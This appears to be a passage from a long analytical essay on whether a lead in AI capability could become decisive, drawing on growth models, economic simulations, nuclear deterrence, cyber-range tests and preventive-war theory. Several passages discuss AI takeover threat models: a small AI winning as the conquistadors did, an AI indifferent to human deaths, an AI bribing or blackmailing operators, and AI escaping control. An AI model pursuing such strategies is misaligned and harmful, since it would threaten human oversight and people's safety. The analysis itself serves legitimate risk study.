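| 12 | 1.3 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 18 | 1.2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 23 | 1.15 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 23.9 | 1.14 times | 2 times | 31 times |

Capability can't become infinite, so real growth would have to stop following the hyperbolic curve before month 24. But for most of the two years, the leader on that curve looks less dangerous than the leader that doubles every three months.

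The follower doesn't catch up in any of the columns. When the ratio falls to 1.14, the follower is still three months behind and the absolute difference hasn't changed. The leader's chance of winning would fall towards 50 percent under Tullock's contest function, which uses ratios, but would stay the same under Hirshleifer's, which uses differences.

### Whether improvements spread

All of this assumes the follower repeats the leader's path three months later. Suppose both sides double every three months, the leader is twice as capable, and then someone finds a way to double every month.

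If each side must find the method for itself, and does so at the same level of capability, the leader speeds up three months before the follower. By the time the follower speeds up, the leader is 8 times as capable. If the method spreads at once, both sides speed up on the same day, so the leader stays twice as capable and its lead shrinks from three months to one. Kokotajlo's correction, that faster progress shortens leads, applies fully only when improvements spread immediately.

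In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a leading AI project's advantage would grow or shrink. Yudkowsky thought an AI system could rewrite its own code and keep the gains to itself, so a small project might outgrow everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by different people, which others would buy or copy, as has happened with most technologies. He thought the whole economy would speed up, with no single project getting far ahead of the rest.

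*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics. It compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder the next improvement has become. Above 1, gains compound from one generation of AI systems to the next, and below 1 they die away. Burtsev shows that sharing can lift a whole field above 1 even when no single organisation is above 1 on its own.

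Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and a further 0.4 from the other's. Each would stay below 1 alone, but together they reach 1.1, so their progress compounds. Burtsev's equations imply that the gap between them depends on the difference between the two numbers. Here the difference is 0.3, which is below 1, so the gap closes while both companies accelerate. AI research could therefore speed itself up, as Yudkowsky expected, without any company increasing its lead. If each company's own improvements instead contributed 1.3 and the other's only 0.2, the difference would be 1.1 and the gap would widen.

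### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. This is already happening to some degree, but which column of the table applies depends on how strong the feedback is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the threshold.

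Progress can be measured by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given capability takes half the computing power. Suppose efficiency doubles while the number of researchers and computers stays the same. If monthly improvement also doubles, efficiency grows exponentially. If monthly improvement less than doubles, each further doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If it more than doubles, each takes less time, so progress accelerates without extra people or machines. This is called self-sustaining acceleration.

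Cunningham and colleagues do not think Good's intelligence explosion is certain, because the difficulty of making new discoveries can grow faster than the machines improve. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

For AI, they assume that research effort has to double each time efficiency does, since both have been roughly tripling every year. They estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must therefore be enough to double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15 percent.

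Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, which is 9 percent per point when compounded over 16 points. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. They conclude that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

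I would be cautious about the distance between 9 and 15 percent.

The threshold depends on how fast efficiency has been improving. The paper cites estimates from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold a year for all methods together. With its other values unchanged, the threshold would be 18 percent at the lower rate and 7 percent at the higher. The average could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the feedback over those nine would already have been at the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

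Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at what would happen once AI systems did all the research on AI software. The RAND economist Sytsma (2026) reports in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that they estimated software had recently been doubling in capability every six months, and thought full automation could plausibly make progress three to six times as fast. At that pace, capability would double every one to two months. If the follower automated its research three months after the leader, the leader would go from 1.4 times as capable as the follower to between 2.8 and 8 times as capable.

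### Compute and training time

Researchers need people or AI systems to think of ideas, and computers to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If AI systems produce ideas a hundred times faster but the company can test only twice as many, most of the extra ideas will have to wait to be tested.

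Some improvements also work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available computing power, and progress resumes only when more chips arrive. A chip shortage would slow everyone's feedback loop but favour whoever has the most chips.

AI systems may improve some parts of training and not others. If half the cost of training comes from steps that AI systems can speed up without limit, and the other half from steps they can't improve at all, efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce growth spurts that fade.

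Training takes time as well. If a new model needs four months of training, a leader three months ahead is less than one generation ahead, however fast its systems work. Burtsev finds that this delay limits how fast gains can compound. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month development cycle, the advantage from a small improvement can at most double every six months on a logarithmic scale. A company that is 10 percent ahead of an otherwise identical rival would be at most 21 percent ahead after six months and 46 percent after a year. A shorter cycle would raise this limit, but more researchers or chips would not.

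Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in work that computers can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, than across all useful abilities. The leader could then be far ahead in AI research while its systems were no better than a rival's at running a factory or negotiating with a government.

### A lead that pays for itself

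A more capable AI system can also extend its lead by earning more money, which can buy more computers. Sytsma's model covers both this route and self-improvement. He uses it to examine when a temporary lead of one economy over another becomes what he calls a decisive economic advantage, a lead that keeps widening by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model tracks three gaps. The gap in technology, x, is how much better the leader's AI systems are. The gap in deployment, z, is how much more widely its economy uses them, and the gap in hardware, h, is how much more computing capacity it has. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means equality, 0.7 means twice as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

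change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h)

change in h = λh × h + μ × y

Here y is the gap in income, which depends on the other gaps. The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h, meaning that the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows. In that case h also replaces z in the equation for technology, because systems have to be running for anyone to learn from them.

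| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How a technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
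| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If λx is negative, a technology gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough that being ahead widens the gap.

When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the gaps close if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ.

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the leader's advantage disappears. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and the advantage grows, even though each gap would close on its own. It grows because better technology leads to wider use, which leads to better technology, faster than the follower can copy either.

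When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead widen its lead by spending its extra income on computers. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.1, this happens when β is above 0.2.

None of these conditions depends on the size of the lead, so Sytsma's model has no critical gap. If gaps close, they close from any starting point, and if they grow, even a 1 percent lead eventually becomes overwhelming. A longer head start only gets the leader to a given gap sooner.

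### What happened in the simulations

Because nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percent a year faster than the follower's.

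| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gaps closed in 20 to 24 percent of runs, almost regardless of the length of the head start. In the remaining runs the gaps were widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

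Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx. Nearly all the others reached that gap by reinvesting income in hardware. Sytsma's summary of the full report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it.

He also tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective policy, "full-stack denial", combined controls on advanced chips with other measures to slow the leader's research and hardware purchases. Its strong form prevented 92.8 percent of the 100-fold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing AI progress, though that figure comes from only about 80 runs. It prevented only 11.5 percent of those that arose with self-reinforcing progress. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which isn't enough to make it negative if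 it starts at 0.3. Even when started earlier, strong denial prevented only about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps with self-reinforcing progress.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

Most of the divergence in the table follows from the range Sytsma chose for λx. In the model, the gaps widen whenever λx is positive, whatever the other values are. Sytsma drew every value uniformly, so that each number in a range was equally likely, and 62.5 percent of the range for λx is positive. The table's figures of 39 to 62 percent are therefore not estimates of the chance that one economy will leave the other behind.

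About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78 percent) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (about 5 percent). The 5 percent figure is the relevant one for readers who are confident that followers will copy faster than leaders improve, and the 78 percent figure is for those who expect the opposite. If the range for λx had ended at 0.1 instead of 0.5, about 40 percent of all runs would have converged, instead of about 20 percent.

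Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.5 from Eth and Davidson's estimates. He took a fourfold speed-up of software progress and assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of such a gain stays with the leader, and the model's results can't help to settle this because the model assumes an answer.

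The calculation also gives a speed at which the gap grows, whereas the model multiplies λx by the gap. A leader whose technology is 100 times as good therefore gains from this feedback 4.6 times as fast as one whose technology is 2.7 times as good. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but remain finite instead of growing without limit.

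The model has only two economies, so no third country can side with the follower. The values never change during a run. Sytsma drew them independently of one another, although an economy that is good at using AI may also be good at building hardware. He presents the results as a description of economic pressures, not a forecast.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader can be richer than all its rivals together without having 100 times their income. According to Sytsma's summary, Davidson (2025) argues in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* that faster growth could make one country dominant through economic size alone.

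A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's to match their combined total. This would take 55 years if its economy grew 2 percent a year faster than theirs, and less than five if it grew 26 percent a year faster, as in Sytsma's 100-fold runs. At the faster rate, it would reach 99 percent of world output in about 25 years.

The formula 2^(L/T) converts this requirement into a lead in time. A threefold increase is about 1.6 doublings. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in 23 years, so the country would have to be 37 years ahead of the rest. If AI made economies double every year, a lead of 19 months would be enough, provided the others followed the same path and did not speed up at the same time.

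Sytsma notes that a decisive economic advantage, meaning more than half of world output, does not imply the ability to coerce anyone. But it can make catching up very hard. If both sides spend a tenth of their income on AI hardware and one is 100 times as rich, the richer side spends as much on hardware in one year as the other earns in ten.

### Diffusion

The main force working against a growing lead is diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge through publication, hiring, imitation or theft. Sytsma notes that this is how Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors.

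A follower has more to copy when it is further behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this by giving the follower a speed of

a + δ × G,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In one calibration δ is 10.6 percent. If the leader would otherwise progress at speed f, the gap stops growing when the follower's speed reaches f, so it settles at

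G = (f − a) / δ.

If the leader's own research gains a tenth of a doubling a month on the follower's and δ is 10.6 percent, the gap settles at 0.94 doublings, which makes the leader 1.9 times as capable. If research on both sides becomes ten times faster but knowledge leaks no faster than before, the gap settles at 9.4 doublings, which makes the leader about 690 times as capable. If leaks also become ten times faster, the leader remains 1.9 times as capable. The 690-fold gap is an extreme version of the exception that Kokotajlo's reader suggested, in which leaks speed up less than research.

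Secrecy could also widen a lead, even without any acceleration. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses an estimate that the follower is four to eight months behind but would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the length of the lead because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. For a six-month lead, a 12-month catch-up time implies that 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the leader kept everything secret, the follower would slow to a fifth of its speed, and after a year the lead would have grown from six months of the leader's progress to almost 16.

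A δ of 10.6 percent would halve a gap in six and a half months if nothing else changed. In Sytsma's simulations, even the fastest diffusion takes more than two years to halve one. Both models could be right, because the first is about the gap between AI developers and the second is about the gap between whole economies. But if technology spread between economies as quickly as it spreads between developers in the calibration, far more of Sytsma's runs would converge.

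A developer that copies a rival's ideas still needs the machines to run them on. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. Sytsma points out that such efficiency gains can close a gap in capability while leaving the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

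## What a lead must be able to do

Suppose a leader wants to disarm a follower that has ten missile submarines. An AI system that can locate nine of them is nine times as good at finding submarines as one that can locate one, but the follower can still retaliate with the tenth. A system that can locate all ten is only 11 percent better than the one that locates nine, but it is the only one that could disarm the follower.

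To end a balance of power, a leader would have to carry out particular tasks, such as disarming a rival or seizing its computers, and each task has a threshold of capability. A lead of a few percent can be decisive if it takes the leader past the threshold, while even a thousandfold lead achieves little if the leader is still below it. Contest functions and growth rates don't capture this because they treat more strength as always better.

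### The conquest of Mexico and Peru

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 Spaniards, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured Atahuallpa, who had just won a civil war for control of the Inca empire. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these conquests to attack the common assumption that an AI system starting in a laboratory, with hardly any money or weapons, would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

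The Spaniards' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Aztecs came close to wiping them out several times. From a list of their equipment, Kokotajlo would have guessed that the Spaniards could beat a force ten times their size, but they beat empires about 10,000 times their size.

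He explains this by treating conquest as largely diplomatic. Conquerors need people to obey them, but they can start small and deal with their rivals one at a time, gaining allies for the next fight with each victory. Native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army while it was still fighting the Aztecs.

Historians put even more weight on those allies. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the conquest would have been impossible without them. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They first fought the Spaniards and then joined them, bringing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat to. Empires in the region usually taxed their subjects and otherwise left them alone, so the Tlaxcaltecs did not expect the direct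 rule that Spain later imposed. According to a review in HistoryNet, the historian Matthew Restall goes further and considers Cortés a mediocre captain who merely survived a civil war between the Aztecs and their neighbours.

*Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey, 2019) argues that Pizarro captured Atahuallpa by ambush, not in battle. Pizarro had offered to fight for him, and Atahuallpa came to the meeting with an unarmed bodyguard, leaving his veterans outside the city. The Spaniards seized him, collected a ransom, executed him and put another Inca prince in his place. They did not think they had conquered an empire. To capture Atahuallpa, they did not have to be stronger than the Inca army, as long as they could get him into a square without it.

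Disease is the other common explanation. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* lists it as a cause of the Inca defeat alongside technology, local alliances and the civil war. *Archaeology* (1999) describes disease as most important for holding the region afterwards. It also reports a suggestion that European diseases reduced the population from about 12 million to 670,000 within a century.

It is unclear how much this weakens Kokotajlo's conclusion. An empire 10,000 times stronger than its invaders would still be 1,000 times stronger if an epidemic made it ten times weaker. But that estimate is reasonable only if an empire loses strength in proportion to the number of people who die. An epidemic can also kill the ruler and his heir, start a war over the succession and leave armies without commanders, which may make the empire far more than ten times weaker.

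The conquests are good evidence that a small actor can win without outweighing everyone else if enough of its potential opponents hate one another more than they hate it. They are much weaker evidence that a modest technical lead is enough by itself, because neither empire was both healthy and united. There are also very few cases. Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had found little and starved, but the Americas had no other empires of that size to attack.

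One commenter on the talk suggested that conquest may have a threshold. If each victory makes the next one easier, a conqueror's final gains depend mostly on how much there is to take and hardly at all on the size of the original advantage. Similarly, the richest people in the world were good enough to stay on top of a business that could grow to the size of the world, without being a million times cleverer or luckier than average. This resembles Sytsma's model, in which even a 1 percent lead eventually becomes overwhelming if gaps tend to grow.

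Conquerors have run into limits, though. Another commenter estimated that the largest empires before modern times seldom ruled more than about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. Slow messengers and quarrelling heirs probably explain part of this. An AI system made of identical copies that communicate instantly might avoid both problems.

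### A monopoly that did not bring control

During the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the American lead was infinite as a ratio of bombs but modest in absolute numbers. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and fewer than 200 at the end of 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own.

To turn their nuclear monopoly into lasting control, the Americans would have had to stop the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb. Destroying a dozen cities would not have done that, because surviving scientists could have resumed their work somewhere else. The Red Army could also have responded by invading Western Europe. Preventing a Soviet bomb would have required troops to occupy a very large country or inspectors to stay in it indefinitely.

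Several hawks, including senior officers, proposed a preventive war anyway, but according to Pimpale the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. One reason was the expected death toll, which repelled Eisenhower. Another was that the task kept getting harder. The American arsenal grew quickly after 1949, but the Soviet Union acquired bombers and then long-range missiles, which a first strike would also have had to destroy. If a leader waits until it is strong enough for today's task, the follower may have made the task harder by then.

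### Second-strike capability

The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that North Korea is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By the r/N calculation it should be helpless, since it has 2 percent of China's population, 7 percent of America's and less than half of South Korea's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this has not helped it to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon concedes that Seoul is so close to the border that North Korea could also devastate it with conventional missiles. So nuclear weapons are probably not the only thing that deters an invasion.

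A state has second-strike capability if it can suffer a surprise attack and then do unacceptable damage to the attacker. In earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it, but a nuclear missile can destroy a city while the defending army is intact. The weaker side can therefore deter the stronger one without matching it. If the attacker wouldn't accept losing five cities, five surviving warheads deter it about as well as 500.

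Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size, strength and skill decide the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the prize can win even if it is weaker. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, probably cares more about staying in power than any other state cares about removing him. In Hirshleifer's example of two equally strong sides, how much each wanted the prize likewise decided who got most of it.

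Nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival better than anything else. Fearon thinks a state with much better AI could take marginal territory from a nuclear power, since few governments would risk their cities for a strip of borderland. A balance of power in which no state can conquer another could therefore still let the state with better AI win many smaller disputes.

For deterrence to work, the follower's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive an attack, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker. According to Pimpale, a decisive strategic advantage has to undermine at least one of these conditions. An attacker could kill the leaders, destroy the weapons, or protect itself with shelters and missile defences. Some attackers may also not care about the harm, such as a dictator who is indifferent to his own citizens' deaths. An AI system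 acting for itself could be similarly indifferent to human deaths, although it would presumably want to keep its data centres and power stations.

### What AI would have to defeat

The threshold for destroying the weapons is very high. Suppose the follower has 50 warheads in different places, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
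|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Between the second row and the last, the attacker gets only 5 percent better at destroying warheads, but its chance of disarming the follower rises from 8 to 95 percent. Whether 95 percent is enough depends on how bad failure would be. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula for deciding whether to attack, a leader that values victory at 100, peace at 50 and nuclear retaliation at −900 should attack only if its chance of success is above 95 percent.

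Fearon doubts that AI could reach such a level against a well-prepared state. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, using thousands of sensors, missiles and people that must all work as planned. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The follower can also make the search harder with decoys. If it hides ten launchers among 90 identical dummies and the attacker has 50 missiles, the chance of hitting all ten real ones is about 1 in 1,700. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be too hard for any computer, however intelligent the AI running on it.

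If AI let an enemy find submarines anywhere in the oceans, a state could move its submarines to large inland lakes, where the enemy's hunting vessels cannot follow. It could also move its launchers according to coin flips, which no amount of intelligence can predict without physical information the attacker lacks.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to missile defence. A shield that stops 90 percent of missiles lets through an average of two out of twenty. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all twenty, it needs about a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each one. If the follower then builds 200 missiles, the improved shield has only a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. The follower can also build missiles that change course in flight, smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities, or hide underwater drones near the leader's ports. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems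 to be partly a response to American missile defence.

Attacking the follower's command system looks more promising for an AI system. The table treats each warhead as a separate problem, but if one flaw let an attacker block all launch orders, the attacker would need to succeed only once, and hiding or dispersing the warheads would not help. Fearon replies that states can cut command systems off from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. He also expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the follower restored control. But a very persuasive AI system might bribe, blackmail or manipulate the people who run a disconnected network, and Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about that.

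Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrents. The disagreement is partly about time. Nearly all of Fearon's countermeasures could work if the follower had years to carry them out. But if a new way of tracking submarines were mostly software, the leader might have it within weeks, while the follower would need years to build different submarines. Fearon also limits his claim to states whose forces are already well prepared. A state with a dozen missiles at known bases is much easier to disarm than one with submarines at sea, and even a decent chance of success might be enough for an AI system willing to gamble.

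Most possible followers have no nuclear weapons. A company that runs the world's second-best AI system, for example, cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons and relies on a government to protect it. If the leader and the follower are both American companies, nuclear deterrence does nothing to preserve the balance between them, so a lead too small to threaten Russia or China could still be enough to defeat every domestic rival.

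### One step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a small lead could ever be decisive. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. People who want their country to race for the most capable AI seem to assume that some level gives its owner control over everyone with weaker systems, even those one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is more plausible that the owner of a level 30 system would dominate those with level 15 systems but not those with level 29 systems.

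A lead can be decisive even when no single step in it is. If each level multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5, a leader one level ahead wins 60 percent of the time, while a leader 15 levels ahead has odds of about 438 to 1.

They also give practical reasons to doubt that anyone will get 15 levels ahead. Military strength depends heavily on large numbers of weapons, and robotics may be too slow for a sudden increase in production. Rivals can also steal models. Most experts put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 would keep out a powerful state's most serious efforts. A rival without spies can still train its own model on the answers that the leader's product gives.

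An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead despite all this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also raise the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which would leave no country with a decisive advantage. That is a good reason for governments not to race, as they argue, but it is no reason to expect a balance of power. A system that escaped its makers and defeated everyone else would still produce a unipolar outcome.

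The one-step argument also requires every level to be a small step, because one large jump could defeat a follower that is only one level behind. Suppose each new level has only a 2 percent chance of containing something that defeats the level below, such as a way to break into any computer network. Over 30 levels, the chance of at least one such jump is 45 percent. The leader would then have to use its advantage before the follower reached the same level. If each level took three months and a takeover took a year, the follower would reach that level long before the takeover was complete.

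Even smooth progress can look like a jump when a task has many steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. A model has to complete a long chain of steps, from breaking in to taking over the whole network. In 2026, newer models completed entire attacks that earlier ones had only partly completed.

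A simple calculation shows how a modest improvement can do this. Suppose a model must complete the 30 steps of an attack in order and has the same chance of completing each one.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 4% |
| 95% | 15 | 21% |
| 99% | 26 | 74% |

If taking over a network requires 30 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes 99 percent of single steps is about 17 times as likely to finish as one that completes 90 percent. The two would seem close on a test that counts single steps, where the first is only a tenth better. But a model that fails after 15 steps may be just a nuisance to the network's owner, while one that completes all 30 controls the whole network.

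The number of attempts also matters. At the lowest level in the table, an attacker who can try ten times has a 35 percent chance of finishing at least once, and at the middle level the chance is 91 percent. Hackers can often try again, whereas a state that launches a nuclear first strike can't. A small lead is therefore most likely to become decisive in many-step tasks that allow retries.

Succeeding on a cyber range is much easier than taking over the world. A simulated network may lack staff who notice an intruder and shut it out, and a real takeover would include steps that do not happen on computers. If those steps are the hardest, being better at the computer-based steps changes little.

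### When both sides improve

The follower can also use its AI to improve its defences, which we have mostly treated as fixed so far. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe use contest functions to model how ground invasions and cyberattacks change as both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

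For example, if 1,000 soldiers guard a border 1,000 kilometres long, they stand a kilometre apart, and an invading army of equal size can gather its troops and walk through a gap. If each side has a million soldiers, the defenders stand a metre apart, leaving no gaps, and only part of the invading army can reach the front at once.

An article in War on the Rocks describes a similar pattern in software. When attacker and defender both begin to find more flaws in a program, the attacker benefits first, because it finds many that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds and repairs every flaw that anyone can discover, leaving the attacker none to use.

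For example, a program might have 20 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker needs to find one flaw that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws the defender finds | Attacker's chance if it searches equally hard | Attacker's chance if it searches twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 86% |
| 50% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
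| 99% | 18% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 2% |

At the lowest level, a twofold lead raises the attacker's chance from 62 to 86 percent. In the last two rows, it makes practically no difference, and neither would a thousandfold lead, because the attacker already finds nearly everything and can only use what the defender has missed. If both sides grow while the ratio between them stays constant, growth eventually protects the weaker side, provided that it is defending, whereas under Hirshleifer's difference formula such growth always makes the stronger side more dominant.

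Fearon also expects AI to favour the defence in ordinary land warfare. Better sensors and targeting help both sides, but the attacker has to expose itself by crossing open ground. But he thinks a side that could find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications might gain a large advantage for a while.

Followers may not have the protection shown in the last two rows for some time. The defender must first find nearly all the flaws in its software and install the repairs, and hospitals, factories and armies often run old software for years. Each new program also brings new flaws. If AI systems write software faster than they check it, the defender could stay near the middle of the table, where the attacker almost always gets in.

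The calculation also assumes that both sides can find the same flaws if they search hard enough. Suppose one of the 20 is so subtle that only the leader's system can recognise it. However long the follower searches, it can repair only the other 19, and the leader still gets in. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is most useful for AI that does more of what attackers and defenders already do. If the leader can do something the follower cannot, spending more on defence may not help, even if the leader's system is only slightly better overall.

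## Rivals who act before the gap opens

A follower that expects the leader to gain a decisive ability can attack or sabotage the leader while their capabilities are still close. A balance of power can therefore break down when the gap is small, or before there is one.

### Why a growing side may be attacked

Rivals may fight even when a deal would suit both better, because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) calls this a commitment problem. It may lead the declining side to start a preventive war, attacking while it still has a good chance of winning.

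In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize every year. The rising side makes a demand, and the declining side accepts it or starts a war. Whoever wins the war decides the division for ever after. The rising side's chance of winning is p1 this year and p2 in every later year. The war costs the declining side c, measured in years' worth of the whole prize. The discount factor δ says how much a gain loses by coming a year later, so if δ is 0.9, 100 units next year are worth 90 today. The declining side attacks at once if

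δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)².

Suppose the prize is 100 units a year, δ is 0.9 and c is 1. The prize is then worth 1,000 units in total, and the declining side gives up 100 units by fighting. The rising side's chance of winning is 50 percent now and 80 percent from next year. If the declining side attacks now, it has an even chance of winning 1,000 units, which is worth 500. Subtracting the 100 units it gives up by fighting leaves 400.

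If the declining side waits, the rising side will demand 90 units a year from next year on: 80 for its chance of winning a war, and 10 more because the declining side would rather give them up than fight. The declining side would keep 10 a year, worth 90 today. Even if the rising side let it have all 100 units this year, its total would be 190, less than it would get by attacking now, so it attacks. Both sides would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 500 to each, to war, but nothing would make the rising side keep to it next year.

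| Rising side's chance of winning now | From next year | What the declining side gets by attacking now | The most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 100 | 190 |
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 190 |
| 20% | 50% | 700 | 460 |

Whether a side attacks depends on how it expects the balance of power to change, and the present gap is a poor guide to that. In the top row, the gap is large but steady, and the weaker side has no reason to attack. In the bottom row, the rising side is much weaker than its rival and will only catch up, yet the rival attacks.

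A leader that pulls ahead slowly is safer from attack than one whose AI systems suddenly speed up their own research. If the rising side's chance went from 50 to 80 percent in five equal yearly steps, the condition would never hold, because the rising side could offset each small step with concessions.

None of this requires a mistake or an aggressive leader. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In his account, the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the oil supply, not because it feared Iraqi troops in America.

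Even when the condition is met and a state would gain from attacking, an attack may not happen. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without launching a preventive attack.

A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Suppose one state wins 70 percent of the time if it attacks and 40 percent if its rival does. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting are worth less than 30 percent of the prize, at least one side will want to strike first however the prize is divided. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive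 wars and pre-emptive attacks.

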